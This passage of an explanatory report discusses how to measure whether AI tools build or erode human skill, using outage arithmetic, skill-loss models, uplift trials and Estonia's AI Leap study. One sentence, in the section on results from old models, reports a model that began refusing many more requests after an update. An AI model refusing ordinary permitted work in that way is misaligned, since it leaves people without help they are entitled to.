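| Labour's share of income | About 60% of US GDP over the past century | A few very highly paid people could keep it high |
| Consumer spending | About 70% of US GDP | People who live on state payments also spend |
| Corporate tax as a share of government revenue | 11.5% on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022 | It also rises in any profitable year |
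| Decisions without human review | 32% of proposed code changes at one software company in 2026 | People may approve work they haven't read |

The labour share figure is a historical baseline, not a 2026 measurement. A small fall in the labour share would prove little, because trade, weaker unions and the growth of large companies can also reduce it. A long fall while AI companies' share of income rose would be more worrying. For comparison with the corporate tax figure, Drago and Laine say that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

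The figure for code comes from the company that set out to double its output. It doesn't cover loans, arrests or welfare claims, where review matters more. Even there, the number of reviews would matter less than how often reviewers overruled the system and whether their decisions stood.

These signs don't show whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A welfare office can switch off its AI system if it still employs people who can assess claims. If it dismissed them ten years ago, it may still have the legal right to switch the system off, but it would have nobody to do the work.

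## How to test a claim about empowerment or dependence

A welfare office could test how much it depends on its AI system by switching it off for a week and seeing whether staff can still assess benefit applications. Most claims about AI are too vague to test this way. "AI makes people less capable" doesn't specify which people, which abilities, or compared with whom, so almost any study can seem to support or refute it.

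Six questions make the claim specific. The table answers them for people who start work as investment analysts.

| Question | Answer for new analysts |
|---|---|
| Whom does the tool affect? | People in their first three years in the job |
| What is the comparison? | Newcomers at similar offices that get the tool three years later |
| What is the outcome? | How accurately they value a company without AI |
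| How long is the period? | Three years |
| What happens if the tool fails? | The office has to meet its deadlines without it |
| Who can change the terms? | The supplier, which can raise the price at a month's notice |

The first four answers turn the slogan into a prediction that could prove false: analysts who use an AI model daily for their first three years will value companies less accurately without it than newcomers who had no such model. The last two are needed because even a firm whose analysts have lost no skill could miss deadlines in an outage or have to accept a price rise.

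Someone who claims that AI empowers people has to answer the same questions.

The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. Some trials gave the comparison group only internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. The same AI model will look much more helpful when compared with internet search alone.

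### Three scores

Let B be the baseline, the score a person would get now if she had never used the tool. C is her score with the tool, and U is her score without it after long use. Suppose an experienced analyst has B = 60, C = 80 and U = 52. She gains 20 points from the tool (C − B) and has lost 8 points of skill (B − U).

If the tool is unavailable for a fraction q of the time, her average score is (1 − q)C + qU. This equals her baseline when

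q = (C − B) ÷ (C − U)

which is 20 ÷ 28, or about 71%. On average she does better with the tool unless it is unavailable more than 71% of the time.

A newcomer who never learned the skill might have U = 30. Her baseline is still 60, because she would score that by now if she had learned the work without AI. The limit falls to 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

A service that was down 40% of the time would soon lose customers. By this calculation, both analysts do better on average with a tool that rarely fails, even though the newcomer never learned to work without it. The limit is much lower when the gain is small. If the tool raised the newcomer's score only to 61, the limit would be about 3%.

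### When an average hides the danger

Suppose ten experienced analysts with these scores work in an office that needs a combined score of at least 550 to meet its deadlines. Their combined score is 600 without AI and 800 with it. If one person's tool fails, the total falls only to 772. But if all ten tools fail together, it falls to 520 and the office misses its deadlines, which never happened before it had AI.

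On 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed on the same morning. ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* reports that the disruption lasted two to three hours, based on the companies' status pages. An outage at SpaceX's data centre in Memphis took down Grok, and SpaceX apologised to other companies that use its computers. OpenAI blamed a routing error of its own, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* attributes Cursor's problems that morning to Grok and Claude failing at once, even though Cursor has several suppliers.

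A three-hour outage takes up about 0.03% of a year, so it would hardly change anyone's average. It could still be a disaster for a hospital whose staff had to rely on their unaided skills during those hours. A second supplier protects a customer only if it keeps working when the first one fails.

The calculation also treats C and U as independent, but people may need their unassisted skill to catch the tool's errors. Suppose 40% of the model's drafts contain a serious error, and a report scores 40 with such an error and 90 without one. An analyst who catches half of these errors submits a bad report 20% of the time and averages 80. If her skill fades until she catches only a quarter, she averages 75. A newcomer who catches none averages 70, and her limit falls from 40% to 25%. A firm that measured C only in the tool's first year could therefore overestimate its later value.

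### Existing skills and new ones

Most of the data on how people use AI comes from AI companies. These records cover millions of conversations, but they mainly show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this the stock–formation gap. The stock is the expertise that exists now, and formation is the process that produces the next generation of expertise.

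Fan compared Anthropic's usage data with the education that 670 American occupations require. Average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that need little preparation. The data is therefore weighted towards skilled work, but it doesn't show how skilled each user is. A request to value a shipping company looks the same whether it comes from a senior analyst who will check the answer or a newcomer who can't check it.

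Finished work can mislead in the same way. Fan cites Rismanchian and colleagues' study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning website. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

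Fan does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the population. The trials that measure unassisted ability involve at most about a thousand people in particular settings, and the large data sets don't measure that ability. Employers and governments can therefore see the gains among skilled workers much more clearly than any effect on learners, good or bad.

### What different studies can establish

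| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Whether a tool changes performance on a set task | Years of use at work may have different effects |
| Field trial | Whether giving people the tool changes their real work | People share tools, drop out or refuse to work without AI |
| Observational study | Whether skill and AI use change together, sometimes over years | Something else may have caused the change |
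| Usage logs | What people ask for and how often | They contain no test of what people can do alone |
| Formal model | What follows from a set of assumptions | The assumptions may be false |

Even in a laboratory, researchers can randomise only part of what matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. Trials of different tools have a similar problem, because researchers can assign a tool but not how pupils use it. One pupil may click through hints without thinking, while another who gets a full answer may check every line.

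The length of a trial matters too. In a trial with 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, cited by Fan, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, by Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. Both trials are more informative about lasting effects than a same-day test, but neither measures effects over a career.

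Field trials are closer to real life, but they need people who will work without AI. METR (2026) had trouble finding them when it repeated its experiment on experienced programmers, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among developers from the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range runs from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most were the most likely to be missing.

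Their refusal shows that they value AI, but not that they have lost any skill. It is just as hard to interpret what people do when they lose access. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four working days. Participants put off tasks and accepted lower standards, and one junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues attribute the disruption to people having reorganised their work around AI, rather than to lost skill. They didn't test anyone's skill, and four days is too short to show whether people would have readjusted.

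Sometimes a government or company creates a comparison by accident. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The effects differed between experienced and inexperienced developers. But people could get around the ban with a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and the study covers only the short term. Paskov and colleagues report that companies could easily create better comparisons, since they often release a product to some customers before others. If they chose the order at random, the later customers would be a fair comparison group.

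Following people for longer helps only if the researchers measure the right thing. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they became much less confident about solving difficult problems alone and checking AI's answers to them. It describes this as an erosion of skill, but confidence is less reliable than a test of skill. For example, the programmers in METR's first experiment were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

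A long study also needs a comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI's help, but their performance before receiving that help was no better in later sessions. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI fell over the weeks. AI may have made them worse, or they may have got bored, and nobody can tell which without a group that never used AI.

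Formal models can show which measurements matter, though they can't settle such questions. In the knowledge-collapse model, for example, the outcome depends heavily on how much less people learn when the reward for learning shrinks.

### Results from old AI models

A careful trial may take a year to run and another to publish, by which time the AI model it tested is obsolete. Researchers can't simply rerun the trial on a new model, as they can a benchmark, because they need new participants. The model may even change during the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing service rather than of one model.

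Measurements of assisted performance go out of date fastest. In METR's first experiment, AI slowed programmers down, but METR's later estimate, though weak, suggests that AI speeds them up. People also get better at using AI, so a beginner who gains nothing from it today may gain a lot in six months.

Findings about lost skill may last longer, because they depend on how much practice people give up rather than on which model they use. But people may give up more practice when the model is better. Suppose a new model raises the experienced analyst's assisted score from 80 to 90, and she relies on it so much that her unassisted score falls from 52 to 40. Her gain rises from 20 points to 30, but the share of the time the tool can be unavailable before she does worse on average than she did without it falls from 71% to 60%. A study of the old model would have underestimated both the benefit and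 the loss.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Some harms are too slow for a short trial to detect. Suppose a tool reduces unassisted scores by one point a year, and a trial can measure the effect to within three points. After three months the loss is a quarter of a point, so the researchers would almost certainly report no significant effect, even though the loss would reach ten points after ten years. Cash and colleagues think it is "far too early to say" with certainty what the long-term effects of handing cognitive work to AI will be.

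People still have to make decisions in the meantime. Imagine a profession that must choose whether to let its trainees use AI freely during a three-year study. If it allows free use and the tool turns out to damage learning, the cost is H. If it restricts the tool and the tool turns out to be harmless, the cost is G, the benefits that trainees and their clients missed. If p is the probability that the tool is harmful, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

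p > G ÷ (G + H)

If G is $20 million and H is $30 million, the profession should restrict the tool if it thinks harm is more than 40% likely. If later training could repair the damage, so that H was only $10 million, the threshold would rise to 67%. So evidence about whether people can recover a skill may matter as much as evidence about whether they lose it.

Waiting for proof of harm before limiting an AI tool can do irreversible damage, and so can waiting for proof of safety before using it. A surgeon who never learned to operate without AI may be too far into her career to start again, while a patient may die because a hospital spent three years waiting for more evidence about a good diagnostic tool. Fan similarly argues that when education failed to keep up with technology in the past, the damage took generations to repair, but that unfounded alarm would keep useful help from people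 who need it.

A profession often has options between full use and none. It could give the tool to half its training offices now and the rest later, which would roughly halve the harm from wrongly adopting or wrongly withholding it and provide a comparison group. Or trainees could work without AI one day a week. If that kept an analyst's unassisted score at 60, her average gain would fall from 20 points to 16, a modest loss for keeping the skill. Nobody knows whether one day would be enough, and Cash and colleagues list the frequency of refresher training as an open question.

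The profession should also decide in advance what result would change its policy, because firms will have built their work around the tool by the time the evidence arrives. Estonia has done part of this for AI Leap, its national programme for AI in schools. In September 2026, before any results on learning were available, the University of Tartu's ethics centre published an analysis of 12 risks. Sutrop, in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*, says the analysis is meant to help the programme succeed, not to slow it down. She adds that people still have to agree on who is responsible for dealing with some of the risks.

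### A study over several years

AI Leap also includes one of the most ambitious trials so far. It is randomised, and researchers from Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are combining chat logs with standardised tests. The programme's first year covered all 154 of Estonia's upper secondary schools and about 20,000 pupils, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. Pupils get a version of ChatGPT that responds with questions instead of answers.

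In an OpenAI trial with more than 300 college students, those offered ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary online resources, with no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, but it acknowledges in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) that a short trial like this can't show whether the gains last.

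The Estonian trial shows how hard it is to study one tool for years. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that only about one in six pupils with a licence uses the platform each week, and that the agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027. The foundation in charge is looking for a supplier to serve until August 2028. Researchers also can't find many pupils who have never used AI, since 90% had already done so by early 2024, according to Sutrop.

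A study of new analysts could allow for these problems. Researchers might follow 6,000 of them at 300 offices for five years. They would assign whole offices at random, because colleagues share tools and advice. A third of the offices would get a model that writes complete valuations, and a third would get one that asks for the analyst's own attempt first. The rest would wait two years for AI, with extra pay to discourage people from leaving or cheating. Researchers could use this last group's scores to estimate the baseline directly for those two years. After that, they could compare only different ways of using AI.

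A trial of such a claim needs thousands of people because the effects may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 100 people in each group. It needs about 400 per group for a difference of 0.2, and about 1,600 for 0.1. It needs more if participants work in the same offices, because colleagues tend to resemble one another. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2.

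Every six months, each analyst would take four tests:

1. Value an unfamiliar company under supervision, without AI.
2. Value another with the newest model.
3. Value a third with an older model that the supplier has agreed to keep unchanged for the whole study.
4. Find the errors that researchers have planted in a finished report.

The first test measures unassisted performance. Comparing the second and third tests shows how much of any improvement comes from better AI rather than a better analyst. The fourth shows whether people can still supervise the tool. Researchers would also record which parts of the work people do themselves. They would have each office work without AI for a week to see whether it could meet its deadlines.

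In the final year, some volunteers would give up AI for three months and take the first test every month. If their scores recovered within weeks, they had probably just fallen out of the habit of working alone. If the scores stayed low, the loss would be much more serious.

The researchers should publish their standards for harm and benefit before they start. They might count it as harm if analysts with the answer-writing model fell at least five points behind the others on the first test and also missed more planted errors. They might count it as a benefit if those analysts did as well as the others on both tests and better with AI. Fan expects mixed results that depend on the task, the user's expertise and how much of the thinking the user does.

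Employers should not see individual scores or conversations, because analysts would then have a reason to hide how they use the tool. The researchers would also need to keep testing people who leave the profession. Otherwise, if those who learned least leave first, the average score will rise even if nobody has learned more.
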